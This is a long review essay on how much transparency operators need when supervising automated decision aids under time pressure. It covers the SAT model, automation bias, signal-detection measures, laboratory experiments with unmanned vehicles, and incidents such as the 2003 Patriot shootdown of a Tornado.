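# How much transparency operators need when supervising automated systems under time pressure

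## Supervising automated advice when time is short

A decision aid is an automated system that recommends an action, which a person then accepts or rejects. Such aids are common in defence, aviation and healthcare, where the person responsible for a decision may have only seconds to make it. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) studied this problem in a laboratory task with 131 students. A map showed two uninhabited vehicles, either of which could search a marked area. The vehicles differed in travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover them, and conditions along a route, such as rain, changed those figures. A decision aid called the Recommender proposed one vehicle as Plan A. Participants had 25 seconds to choose between Plan A and the other vehicle, Plan B, and running out of time counted as an error. The Recommender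 was wrong on a quarter of the missions.

The screen could show little more than the Recommender's proposal, or also how it had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had taken into account. Transparency means showing the operator what an automated system is doing or proposing, why, and what it predicts will happen. Researchers usually grade it in cumulative levels, often with the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model.

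More transparency may help an operator under time pressure without reducing the errors that the pressure causes. Suppose extra information adds five correct decisions in every hundred, whether the time limit is long or short, and the short limit reduces correct decisions by ten in every hundred. Operators with the short limit then do better with the extra information, but they still make ten fewer correct decisions per hundred than operators who have the same information and a long limit. Time pressure here means a limit short enough to change how people gather or weigh information. Even a limit of a few seconds does not count if nobody comes near it.

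On 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the battery's radar marked the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters) heading straight for the battery. The soldiers sent an electronic identification query and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

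The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that the Patriot computer's classification criteria were far too broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a friendly aircraft in descent could meet them. A crew that knew this might have waited, and the board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the board also blamed training that taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, a lack of communications equipment that left the battery without the wider air picture, and a fault in the Tornado's identification system. A more transparent display would have addressed only some of these problems.

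### Three supervisory roles

Answering an automated system's proposals is one of several ways to supervise it. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments on transparency and sorts them by what the participants had to do. In six of the experiments, participants answered proposals. For instance, some acted as air traffic controllers and accepted or rejected advice on keeping aircraft apart, while others were airline pilots who checked the alternative landing sites that a flight planner recommended.

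In five more experiments, participants supervised a system that acted by itself and intervened when something went wrong. For example, licensed operators watched an automated agent run a simulated nuclear plant and stepped in at interruptions. In a much simpler task, participants put a robot back on its track whenever it strayed. In the remaining six experiments, participants only monitored the system. For example, they followed a robotic squad member on video and read its status display while looking out for threats, but could not change what the robot did.

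Time pressure affects each role differently. An operator who responds to proposals knows when the decision begins, because the proposal appears, and usually knows when it ends. An operator who supervises and can intervene must first notice that a decision is needed, so a display that speeds up the choice helps little unless it also draws attention to the problem. An operator who only monitors makes no decisions about the automation, so experiments on that role can measure understanding, workload or performance on another task, but not how accurately operators accept or reject proposals.

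A crew can have either of the two active roles with the same equipment. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare the Patriot missile system's engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system identifies and ranks threats, but a person must order each engagement. In automatic mode, it fires at targets that meet set parameters unless a person stops it. In some of the Patriot's friendly-fire incidents in 2003, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a misidentified track. These incidents suggest that requiring a person's approval does not guarantee that they exercise independent judgement.

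### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

Parasuraman and Riley set out the standard terms for such failures in 1997. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, and disuse is neglect or underuse of it, often because of false alarms. In experiments where people accept or reject advice, researchers use the terms more narrowly, counting accepted wrong advice as misuse and rejected correct advice as disuse.

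Automation bias is one explanation of misuse. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, quote a definition of it as treating the aid's output as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias can lead people to follow a wrong directive (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the aid did not flag it (an error of omission).

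*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which eighty students worked through simulated flights, tracking a moving target, reporting waypoints and watching gauges. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, against 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave a directive that conflicted with the gauges or the map. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these six directives, although they knew that the other instruments were always accurate and the aid was not.

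The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, so excessive trust does not explain the result. The aid improved overall performance: students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. But it also produced a kind of error that hardly occurred without it.

Checking automated advice less often can be sensible. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) draw on models of attention in which people look at information according to its expected value and the time and effort needed to reach it. If an aid has nearly always been right, checking it rarely reveals an error, so operators check less and miss its occasional errors. If it has often been wrong, they check more and may reject good advice. Time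 pressure plausibly makes the time needed for checking matter more, because operators have little to spare. Competing work may have the same effect. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) links complacency towards automation to situations in which manual tasks compete for the operator's attention. Reliance on AI advice also rose under time pressure in a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026).

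### Measuring the accuracy of decisions

Two proportions describe how an operator handles advice. The hit rate (H) is the share of correct advice the operator accepts, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice the operator rejects. The false alarm rate (FA) is the share of wrong advice the operator accepts, or 100% minus the correct rejection rate. Disuse is the share of correct advice the operator rejects, or 100% minus H, and misuse is the same as FA.

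Neither proportion means much alone. Somebody who accepts everything has a perfect hit rate and catches no errors. Researchers therefore borrow two measures from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general leaning towards one answer:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.88) is about 1.175 and z(0.30) is about −0.524. Sensitivity, d′, is zero when the operator accepts wrong advice as often as correct advice, and it grows as the two rates move apart. Response bias, c, is zero when the rates of misuse and disuse are equal, and negative when the operator tends to agree with the advice.

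In an invented example of how the measures behave, an aid gives advice in 50 cases and is right in 40. The operator works through the cases once with little information about the aid's reasoning and once with more.

| Invented example | Little information | More information |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted (of 40) | 88%, about 35 cases | 93%, about 37 cases |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 10) | 70%, 7 cases | 70%, 7 cases |
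| Sensitivity, d′ | about 1.70 | about 2.00 |
| Response bias, c | about −0.33 | about −0.48 |

With little information, d′ is 1.175 + 0.524, or about 1.70. With more information, z(H) rises to about 1.476, which raises d′ to 2.00. The increase reflects a real improvement in the accuracy of the operator's decisions, but it comes entirely from accepting correct advice about two more times. The operator still catches 7 of the 10 errors and misses 3.

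The value of c has moved further towards agreement, although the operator accepts no more wrong advice than before, because c depends on both rates and the hit rate has risen. If sensitivity had reached 2.00 while c stayed at −0.33, the hit rate would have been about 91% and the correct rejection rate about 75%, so the operator would also have caught more errors. In the example, the stronger tendency to agree cancels that improvement.

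Tatasciore and colleagues gave 64 participants no information about the Recommender's confidence. Among these participants, more transparency raised the hit rate from 85% to 91%, while the correct rejection rate went from 72% to 73%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Mean d′ rose from 1.79 to 2.18, and mean c moved from −0.23 to −0.40. Researchers calculate d′ for each participant and then average, so a published d′ need not match what the formula gives for the average rates. If wrong acceptances do the most harm, as they did for the Patriot crew, the correct rejection rate deserves more attention than d′. But it is less precise than the hit rate, because each participant received only 25 pieces of wrong advice per block, compared with 75 pieces of correct advice. A single decision therefore shifts the correct rejection rate three times as far as it would shift the hit rate.

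Hit rates from different experiments may not be comparable. Gegoff and colleagues counted a hit only if the participant accepted correct advice and also judged correctly whether the information behind it was accurate. Advice can be correct even when it is based on inaccurate information, and a participant who accepted such advice without noticing the inaccuracy did not score a hit.

### Measuring workload and situation awareness

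Accuracy can improve with a drawback that appears only when the operator has other work to do. Workload is the mental demand of a task, and its most familiar measure is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. In one experiment, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues used a version in which participants rated mental, physical and temporal demand, effort, performance and frustration from 0 to 100. Participants then compared the six scales in pairs, choosing which contributed more to their workload, and these choices weighted the overall score. In a second experiment, the researchers instead gave participants five seconds after every mission to rate their workload from 1 to 10. A single rating after each mission tracks changes in workload more closely but gives less information about their source.

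Other researchers infer workload from eye movements or from performance on a second task, but every method is open to dispute. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an experiment in which transparency raised NASA-TLX scores mainly because participants rated physical demand higher. The experimenters suspected that participants had reported the effort of reading extra text as physical effort.

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers pause a simulation and ask participants questions with checkable answers. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), participants rate their own awareness. One experiment in the review used both, and transparency improved SAGAT scores but not SART scores. van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that SART may reflect people's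 confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself. Testing operators' knowledge is therefore safer than relying on their ratings, since they may feel well informed and be wrong.

Some experimenters directly measure whether operators check automated advice. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could verify advice with a calculator at a small financial penalty, and the researchers recorded how often they did.

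### Why more information could help or hurt

Extra information could either help or hinder an operator under time pressure. Operators need time to find it, read it and relate it to everything else on the screen, but it can also spare them from working things out themselves. Van de Merwe and colleagues set out both arguments and add that the design of the display may matter as much as the amount of information on it.

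In the vehicle task, a participant with low transparency who wants to check Plan A must find the conditions on each vehicle's route, add or subtract their effects, compare the two vehicles on three measures and weigh the results. With high transparency, bar graphs show the Recommender's results for those sums, with a green border around the better vehicle. This saves a good deal of arithmetic if the sums are right. But if the Recommender has failed to account for a storm, the graph shows an unadjusted score and no storm symbol, and the participant has to look at the map to discover the omission. The graph speeds up the calculation much more than the search for omissions, and a hurried participant may read it without checking the map.

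The calculator experiment gives some support to this worry, because participants with more transparency verified the advice less and their decisions were no more accurate. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on AI assistants as showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large controlled experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on correct and incorrect answers alike, while citations of sources went with less over-reliance. Citations may help because they give the reader somewhere to check, whereas an explanation may only make the answer look complete.

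Operators can also fail to use correct information on their screens. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship with the AEGIS air defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported that it was military and descending.

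Most laboratory studies, however, have found that greater transparency leaves decision times unchanged or shortens them, according to Gegoff and colleagues. But the time limits in these experiments were often generous, and Gegoff and colleagues allowed 60 seconds. In the 25-second vehicle task, participants who saw no confidence information took about 12 seconds to make a correct decision with low transparency and just under 11 with high transparency. Few of them can have been short of time. The same group had needed about 14 seconds in practice missions without any aid. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, compared a 25-second limit with one of 12 seconds, which is less time than people in the similar vehicle task typically took to work out the answer unaided.

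## How levels of transparency are defined

Engineers use "transparency" in two nearly opposite senses. In remote operation and computer networking, technology is transparent if it works so smoothly that users forget about it and think only about their task. In research on supervising automation, a system is transparent if the operator can see how it works. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) calls these "seeing-through" and "seeing-into" transparency. Philosophers make a similar distinction between transparency in use and reflective transparency, according to *Through the Looking-Glass* (2024), a paper on AI systems that manage companies' knowledge.

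Seeing through works well for automation that needs no supervision. Electronic stability control corrects a car's skid without involving the driver, and Skraaning and colleagues see little reason to display how it does so. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when such automation fails. Boeing had given the aircraft larger engines, mounted further forward, which made it easier for pilots to climb too steeply and risk a stall. To compensate, Boeing installed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down whenever a sensor indicated too steep an angle. Boeing assumed that MCAS would work reliably in the background and left it out of the flight crew manual.

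Sensor faults then triggered MCAS on two flights, Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302. The pilots struggled against automation whose activity they could not see, and both aircraft crashed. Skraaning and colleagues think seeing-into transparency could have helped the pilots greatly. Experiments on decision aids concern seeing-into transparency, because an operator has to pay attention to the automation to accept or reject its proposal.

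### The SAT model

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, introduced the SAT model. It defines transparency as how well an interface helps an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. An agent here is a computer system that can act with some independence, such as a robot or a program that plans routes for several vehicles.

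The model takes its three-part structure from Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness. Chen and colleagues applied the theory's three steps (perceiving, understanding and anticipating) to what an operator needs to know about the agent itself.

Chen and colleagues also drew on the beliefs, desires and intentions framework, which computer scientists use to describe rational agents. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, desires are its goals, and intentions are the goals it has committed to achieving. Lee's work on trust in automation gave Chen's team the idea that operators need to see a system's purpose, process and performance, or roughly what it is for, how it works and how reliable it is.

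Level 1 of the resulting model covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it has considered, such as no-fly zones or limited fuel. Level 3 covers its predictions of the action's likely consequences and chance of success or failure, along with the uncertainty in those predictions.

In an invented example, a small boat is missing at sea and a decision aid proposes sending uninhabited vehicle A, although vehicle B is nearer. The operator would see the following at each level.

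| SAT level | On the operator's screen |
|---|---|
| 1: goals and proposed action | Goal: find missing boat, sector 4. A and B both ready. Proposal: send A by northern route. |
| 2: reasoning | Fog over sector 4. A has radar; B has only a camera. B is nearer, but sensor type outweighs travel time. Southern route crosses a no-fly zone. |
| 3: projected outcomes and uncertainty | A arrives in 9 minutes, B in 5. Chance of finding the boat within an hour: A 70–85%, B 30–50%. Weather report is two hours old, so fog may have cleared. |

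An operator who sees only Level 1 might notice on the map that B is nearer and reject a good proposal. The reasons at Level 2 prevent that mistake. They also let the operator check the proposal. An operator who has just heard over the radio that the fog has lifted can see that the main argument for A no longer holds. With Level 3, the operator doesn't have to work out how fog, sensors and distance combine, and can easily compare the two vehicles.

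Chen and colleagues expected that extra information would generally increase workload, but that Level 3 could partly offset the increase by doing calculations for the operator. They expected transparency to lower trust in an unreliable agent when it revealed the agent's weaknesses, which would reduce misuse.

Chen and colleagues describe the SAT levels as different aspects of transparency, some of which a display may omit. Endsley's stages, in contrast, build on each other, so a person has to perceive and understand a situation before predicting what comes next. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome (Levels 1 and 3). They offered this as an illustration, without experimental evidence.

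In the boat example, leaving out Level 2 would cut the text on the screen by about a third, but then only the last line of Level 3 would hint that the proposal depends on fog. Without that line, the estimates of 70–85% and 30–50% would look just as convincing if the fog had cleared. The shorter display is therefore better suited to an operator who mainly needs to compare outcomes than to one who needs to catch false assumptions.

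### Where uncertainty belongs

Chen and colleagues put uncertainty in Level 3 because predictions are rarely certain, but an agent's information about the present may also be uncertain. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes a display for a robotic squad member that surrounded a hazard's icon with a larger, fainter area when the robot did not have the hazard's exact location. An operator could use this information to judge the robot's reasoning as well as its predictions.

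In several later experiments, researchers separated uncertainty from the other predictions and added it last. In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) label the resulting displays 1, 1+2, 1+2+3 and 1+2+3+U, where U stands for uncertainty. Researchers can then measure what uncertainty information contributes when an operator already has everything else.

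The age of information is harder to assign to a level. The 2014 report uses an old weather report as an example of the limitations that Level 3 should reveal. But in an experiment on rerouting a convoy, researchers treated the age of a report as additional reasoning, which belongs to Level 2. The 2014 report also lists an agent's past performance under both levels. These overlaps matter to anyone who wants to know which level improved a decision, though they matter little to a designer using the model as a checklist.

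### Lyons's model and van de Merwe's layers

A year before the SAT model appeared, Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, had proposed sorting information by subject, without ranking it in levels. Four of his categories cover what a robot should convey to a person:

- The intentional model explains why the robot exists and how it generally behaves, including whether it might override a human instruction.
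- The task model covers its current goals, progress, capabilities and errors.
- The analytical model explains how it reaches decisions.
- The environment model covers conditions such as terrain, weather, threats and time limits.

Lyons gives the example of a search robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. The behaviour makes sense if the operator knows that the robot is checking a victim for signs of life, but if it is supposed to be returning to base, something has probably gone wrong. His example for the analytical model is a robot that combines satellite images with data from ground sensors. An operator who knows this has a reason to take more manual control after learning that somebody has compromised the ground sensors.

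Two further categories concern the robot's information about the people it works with. The teamwork model shows how people and the robot have divided the work, and the human state model shows whether the robot has detected that a person is tired, distressed or overloaded. The SAT model had no equivalent of these categories in 2014, and Lyons has no separate category for projected outcomes, which make up most of SAT Level 3.

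Lyons also points out that training as well as displays can make a system transparent, by teaching operators a robot's purpose and methods. He warns that displays with too much information may confuse operators. Training is useful when time is short because operators don't have to read what they already know. For example, training could have warned the Patriot crew of 2003 about the computer's broad criteria, but the crew would still have needed a display to show that those criteria were affecting the classification of a particular aircraft.

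van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2023), start from the steps by which a system processes information. It acquires data, analyses them, selects a decision and carries it out. One might expect a display to present this information in the same order. But the researchers argue that a supervisor first needs to know whether the system can avoid a collision at all, and should look into its reasoning only after that. Their layers therefore begin with the decision and work backwards.

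Their example shows a radar screen with another ship approaching head-on. The minimum display draws the supervised ship's planned track for the next 18 minutes and shows that it will give way by turning 12 degrees to starboard. The next layer adds the system's analysis, marking the ship on a collision course in red and another relevant ship in orange. It also shows where there is room to manoeuvre and the factors the system used to choose a safe speed. The last layer identifies every target the system has detected and reports the status of its sensors. The researchers designed these layers for an experiment with navigators.

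Both this maritime scheme and the SAT model start with what the system proposes to do and then explain why, but they present the underlying data at different points. The maritime scheme shows the full set of input data only in its final layer, whereas the SAT-based display for the robotic squad member put the robot's perception of its surroundings in Level 1. The maritime scheme also has no separate layer for predicted outcomes. It shows the planned track at the start and gives the predicted distance at which two ships will pass as part of the analysis. The "highest" level of transparency may therefore have given operators mainly sensor data in one study and mainly forecasts in another.

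### What a level leaves unclear

Chen and colleagues did not require the SAT levels to be cumulative, but experimenters have usually added each level to the ones below it. A display that always includes Level 1 can also include Level 2, Level 3, both or neither. Most experiments have left out the combination of Levels 1 and 3, which Chen and colleagues suggested for urgent decisions.

Suppose that participants make 70% of decisions correctly with Level 1, 80% with Levels 1 and 2, and 82% with all three. The last two-point gain might mean that projected outcomes are of little use, or it might be small because participants had already inferred the outcomes from the reasons. In the second case, adding outcomes alone to Level 1 might have raised accuracy from 70% to 81%. The stacked experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities, and the difference is crucial for an operator who has time to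 read only one kind of information. The display with all three levels also contains the most material, so if accuracy had fallen, the cause might have been clutter rather than the projected outcomes themselves. Some later experiments have separated the kinds of information.

Labels such as "high" and "medium" cause further confusion. Bhaskara reviewed five studies and gave their displays a shared set of names based on how much information each contained. The table lists the information added at each level.

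| Participants' task | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between plans for several vehicles | Basic plan | Reasons | Uncertainty | Not tested |
| The same task in a follow-up study | Not tested | Basic plan and reasons | Projected outcomes | Uncertainty |
| Monitoring a robotic squad member | Status and location | Reasons | Projected outcomes | Uncertainty |
| Choosing a route for a team of soldiers | Routes coloured by the energy or time they needed | Reasons | Projected use of resources | Not tested |
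| Rerouting a convoy | Recommended change | Reason for it | Age of the information | Not tested |

The lowest display in the follow-up study had the same kind of content as the middle display in the original. Comparing the lowest and highest displays therefore measures the combined effect of reasons and uncertainty in the original study, but of outcomes and uncertainty in the follow-up. In the task with the team of soldiers, even the lowest display coloured the routes by the resources they required, which is arguably a prediction. If "high" transparency improves decisions in one of these tasks but not in another, the explanation may be that participants saw different information.

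A level also specifies what the operator should learn, but not how long learning it takes. The boat example contains about 75 words across the three levels. At an ordinary silent reading pace of four words a second, an operator would need about 19 seconds to read them. Levels 1 and 3 alone would take about 12 seconds, which is all of the shorter time limit that Tatasciore and Loft tested. A well-designed graphic might convey the same content much faster. Chen and colleagues describe a proposal in which the size of each vehicle's icon shows how soon the vehicle could arrive, and the icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the task. The operator could then see at a glance why the nearest vehicle was a poor choice.

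Format can affect judgement as well as speed. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise in the probability of success from 95% to 99% looks small, but the same change expressed as odds is from 19:1 to 99:1. They recommend considering ranges instead of single probabilities, and graphics for comparing uncertainties, although they acknowledge that the evidence on the best format is unclear. A display does not have to follow any of these recommendations to count as Level 3.

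A level also doesn't determine when information should appear. The analysis of navigators' tasks that van de Merwe and colleagues used for their layers identified what a supervisor might need to know, but not how much to show at once or when. If the system shows its reasons together with a proposal, the operator has to divide their time between the two. Showing the reasons a minute earlier, while the operator is waiting, might help more, if the system has them by then.

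### How well the models have held up

*A Review of Transparency (seeing-into) Models* (Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson, 2020) compared four models by their guidance on what to disclose, how and when, to help researchers choose one that suits their application. In the same year, Jamieson and his co-authors on the nuclear report, Skraaning and Joe, were more critical of the SAT model, writing that it would be "premature" to accept it as either verified or validated.

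They used "verification" to mean checking that displays express the model consistently. They found that designers had put similar content at different levels, sometimes within a single display, and that even displays from the laboratory that had developed the model were inconsistent. Validation meant testing whether transparency has the effects that the model predicts. They found the strongest support for effects on task performance and trust, which sometimes improved as levels were added, but the results varied between experiments. Evidence of effects on workload was limited, and evidence on situation awareness was sparse and weak.

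The two problems are connected because, if researchers disagree about what Level 3 contains, a disappointing result may reflect a flaw in the model or only in one version of it, and a good result is equally hard to generalise. Reasons and projected outcomes may still be useful to operators, but a designer cannot assume that a higher SAT level will produce better decisions.

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues had defended the model two years before this criticism. Drawing on three research programmes (the robotic squad member, the convoy and the vehicle plans), they concluded that it remained an effective tool for building shared understanding and appropriate trust. But they thought the original version might be insufficient for complex military environments, and they proposed an expanded one, the Dynamic SAT model.

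The expanded model keeps goals and actions, reasoning, and projections as its three components, but treats them as influencing one another during a mission. It also makes transparency two-way. For example, an operator who knows from an intelligence report that one of the agent's constraints is irrelevant could tell the agent to ignore it and plan again. This might correct an error that a one-way display would only reveal, but the operator would need time to give the instruction and assess the new plan.

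## Early experiments with unmanned vehicles: adding reasons and projected outcomes

The first researchers to compare levels of transparency mostly studied what each kind of information adds to a decision, and did not study time pressure. When Bhaskara reviewed the field in 2017, nobody had tested whether time pressure or extra work would weaken the benefits of transparency. The early experiments are still the place to start, because a test with a short time limit is hard to interpret without knowing how the same information affects decisions at an ordinary pace.

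### Defending a base with an agent's help

Several of the experiments come from IMPACT, a US military research project on managing mixed teams of unmanned vehicles. Participants act as operators and defend a base with a team that includes aircraft and ground vehicles. For every mission, an agent offers Plan A, its top recommendation, and Plan B, its second choice. The operator accepts Plan A or rejects it in favour of Plan B.

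Before each mission, participants track each vehicle's location and condition. They also receive four messages, which may be patrol reports, updates on a vehicle or intelligence from the commander. Only two matter for the mission. Once the objective arrives, participants compare the plans on speed, sensor coverage and the vehicles' capabilities, and have to respect the commander's wishes.

The messages can give an operator information that the agent lacks. In a hypothetical case, the agent proposes sending the fastest aircraft to inspect a suspicious boat, but the operator has received a message that the commander wants to keep that aircraft over the main gate. Plan A is then wrong, even though the screen shows the aircraft's speed correctly. To catch the error, the operator has to remember the message and see that it conflicts with the plan.

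### Adding reasons and uncertainty

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado, Rupp and colleagues gave every participant three versions of the agent's display, with eight missions on each. On three of the eight missions, outside information such as the commander's intentions made Plan A the wrong choice.

The simplest version gave only the basic plan, such as a sector search involving a friendly boat. The middle version added the agent's reasons. A text box explained how speed, coverage, the vehicles' capabilities and the environment affected the recommendation, and a sprocket-shaped graphic showed these factors as wedges of different sizes and colours. The fullest version also showed uncertainty. A wedge or vehicle icon became transparent where the agent lacked firm information, and a line of text stated what was uncertain, such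 as how fog would affect speed.

Bhaskara gives the rates for the two fuller displays and their gains over the simplest one. The first column below is derived from these figures. The last three rows are approximate because they are based on average rates rather than each participant's results.

| | Basic plan | Plan and reasons | Plan, reasons and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 76% | 87% | 89% |
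| Wrong advice rejected | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| All decisions correct | 68% | 80% | 86% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.83 | 1.57 | 2.10 |
| Response bias, c | −0.29 | −0.34 | −0.17 |

An operator who always accepted Plan A would have been right on 62.5% of missions. Participants who saw only the basic plan did little better than that. When they also saw the agent's reasons, they judged both good and bad advice more accurately. When the display also showed uncertainty, they accepted correct advice only two percentage points more often, a difference that could be due to chance, but rejected wrong advice 14 points more often. In the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, however, a fuller display mainly helped people accept good advice and hardly helped them catch errors.

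A statement of uncertainty may help participants catch errors because it identifies a weak point in the plan. A participant who reads that fog could slow the vehicle and remembers a patrol report about the weather knows to compare the two. A list of reasons also includes the weak point, but among several strong ones.

Each participant saw only three wrong recommendations with each display, so a single decision changed that participant's rejection rate by 33 percentage points. Because the same people used all three displays, they may also have carried habits from one to the next. For example, someone who has read several warnings about fog might keep looking for fog with a display that doesn't show them. But using the same people does rule out the possibility that a more able group happened to get the fullest display.

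Mercado and colleagues found no increase in response time when participants were given more information, and neither the participants' ratings nor the objective measures showed an increase in workload. This was encouraging, because earlier research had found that transparency improved performance but slowed responses and increased workload. However, Mercado and colleagues varied only the information, not the time available, and participants using the fullest display might not have managed equally well in half the time. The average response time could also have stayed the same because participants spent longer reading and less time working things out.

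Participants rated their trust in the agent's analysis separately from their trust in its decisions. Trust in the analysis stayed the same across the three displays. Mercado and colleagues had expected this, because the information behind the recommendations was always accurate, even when a recommendation was wrong. With the fullest display, participants trusted the agent's decisions more than with the simplest, and they also rejected more of its bad advice. These two results are compatible, because a person who can see when an adviser is likely to be wrong has good reason to rely on it the rest of the time.

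### Separating projections from uncertainty

Mercado and colleagues added uncertainty to the agent's reasons, so their experiment could not measure the effect of forecasting each plan's outcome. Later work in the IMPACT project included such forecasts. Bhaskara describes a 2016 study by Stowers and others in which even the simplest display contained the plan and the reasons for it. That display showed how much weight the agent gave to time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage, along with short statements about the vehicles, such as which aircraft was the fastest.

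The next display also showed how well each plan would probably do on the same four measures, including, for instance, which vehicle would arrive first. The fullest display added a list of the information the agent lacked and the assumptions it had used instead. In one mission, nobody could tell how long a search for a man would take, and the agent assumed that the vehicles would find him quickly. Operators can easily challenge an assumption when the display shows it clearly. For example, an operator who has just read a report of poor visibility can see at once that the plan may take longer.

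Participants accepted correct advice least often with reasons alone and most often with the fullest display. Stowers and colleagues did not publish statistical tests of these differences, so it is unclear how much projections and uncertainty each contributed. However, participants found the display with projections the most usable and the one with uncertainty the least.

The same split between performance and ratings appears in other accounts of the project. According to *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), usability seemed to fall when the interface showed uncertainty, while performance improved and operators relied more on key parts of the interface. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017), in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, warn that showing uncertainty may reduce trust as well as usability. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy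 Teaming Effectiveness*, found only that showing uncertainty did not increase trust further. A designer who relied on operators' preferences might therefore remove information that helped Mercado's participants catch errors.

The project's later journal article, *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), gives firmer evidence that participants performed better with more transparency. Their trust was also better calibrated, meaning that it more closely matched whether the agent was right. They did not report a significant increase in workload, but they took longer to respond. The researchers thought this was probably because participants had more information to process.

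The article says the first of the three displays showed basic information, the second added reasons, and the third also added uncertainties. Unlike Bhaskara's description of the 2016 study, it does not list projections separately. The improvement it reports is therefore good evidence that reasons and uncertainties help together, but it does not establish that projected outcomes help by themselves.

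Stowers and colleagues call the loss of speed small, but whether it matters depends on the deadline. If a decision takes nine seconds and extra information adds three, an operator with 25 seconds will hardly notice the delay, while one with 12 seconds has no time left to check the advice or handle an interruption. Stowers and colleagues varied the display but not the deadline, so they could not observe what people leave out when they don't have the extra seconds. Participants might skip the added text and decide as they would have without it. They might also read only part of it, which could be worse if they read the reasons for a plan but not the doubts about it.

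More information slowed decisions in this experiment but not in Mercado's, and the reason is unclear. The displays differed in wording and layout as well as content, and a sprocket with coloured wedges may take less time to read than statements about two plans. If so, the extra time is due to the format at least as much as to the level of transparency.

### A contrary result from Australia

A 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues went against the IMPACT findings. According to a summary by Tatasciore and colleagues, participants given more transparency showed more automation bias, rejected wrong advice less often and had poorer sensitivity.

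The loss of sensitivity is the most troubling of these results because a stronger tendency to agree does not by itself produce it. In an invented example, operators accept 80% of correct advice and 30% of wrong advice, which gives a d′ of about 1.37. A fuller display then makes them more likely to agree, and they accept 45% of the wrong advice. If they could still tell good advice from bad as well as before, they would also accept about 89% of the correct advice. If they accept only 85%, d′ has fallen to about 1.16, which means they have also become worse at telling the two apart.

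The general type of task cannot easily explain the conflict. Army slides from 2021, published by the National Academies, list the Australian experiment next to the IMPACT studies as SAT-based research on mission planning with aerial and ground vehicles. The results must differ because of details such as how participants used the information, where the errors came from or how often they occurred.

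Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people do not always process detailed information thoroughly enough to check the advice. The calculator experiment in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* gives some support for this. The researchers used payments to make some decisions riskier than others. On the riskier decisions, participants checked the advice more often and rejected more of the wrong advice. Greater transparency reduced checking without improving accuracy.

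The researchers counted the reduction in checking as a benefit, partly because it saved time. Participants with more transparency no longer spent extra time on the risky decisions. This could help an operator with a strict deadline, provided that the display supplies what the operator would otherwise work out with the calculator. If participants had instead become more willing to trust the advice, they would have saved time by skipping the step that catches errors. The unchanged accuracy suggests that, on balance, neither effect was large in this task, though in the 2021 experiment the harm from reduced checking may have outweighed the benefit of the display.

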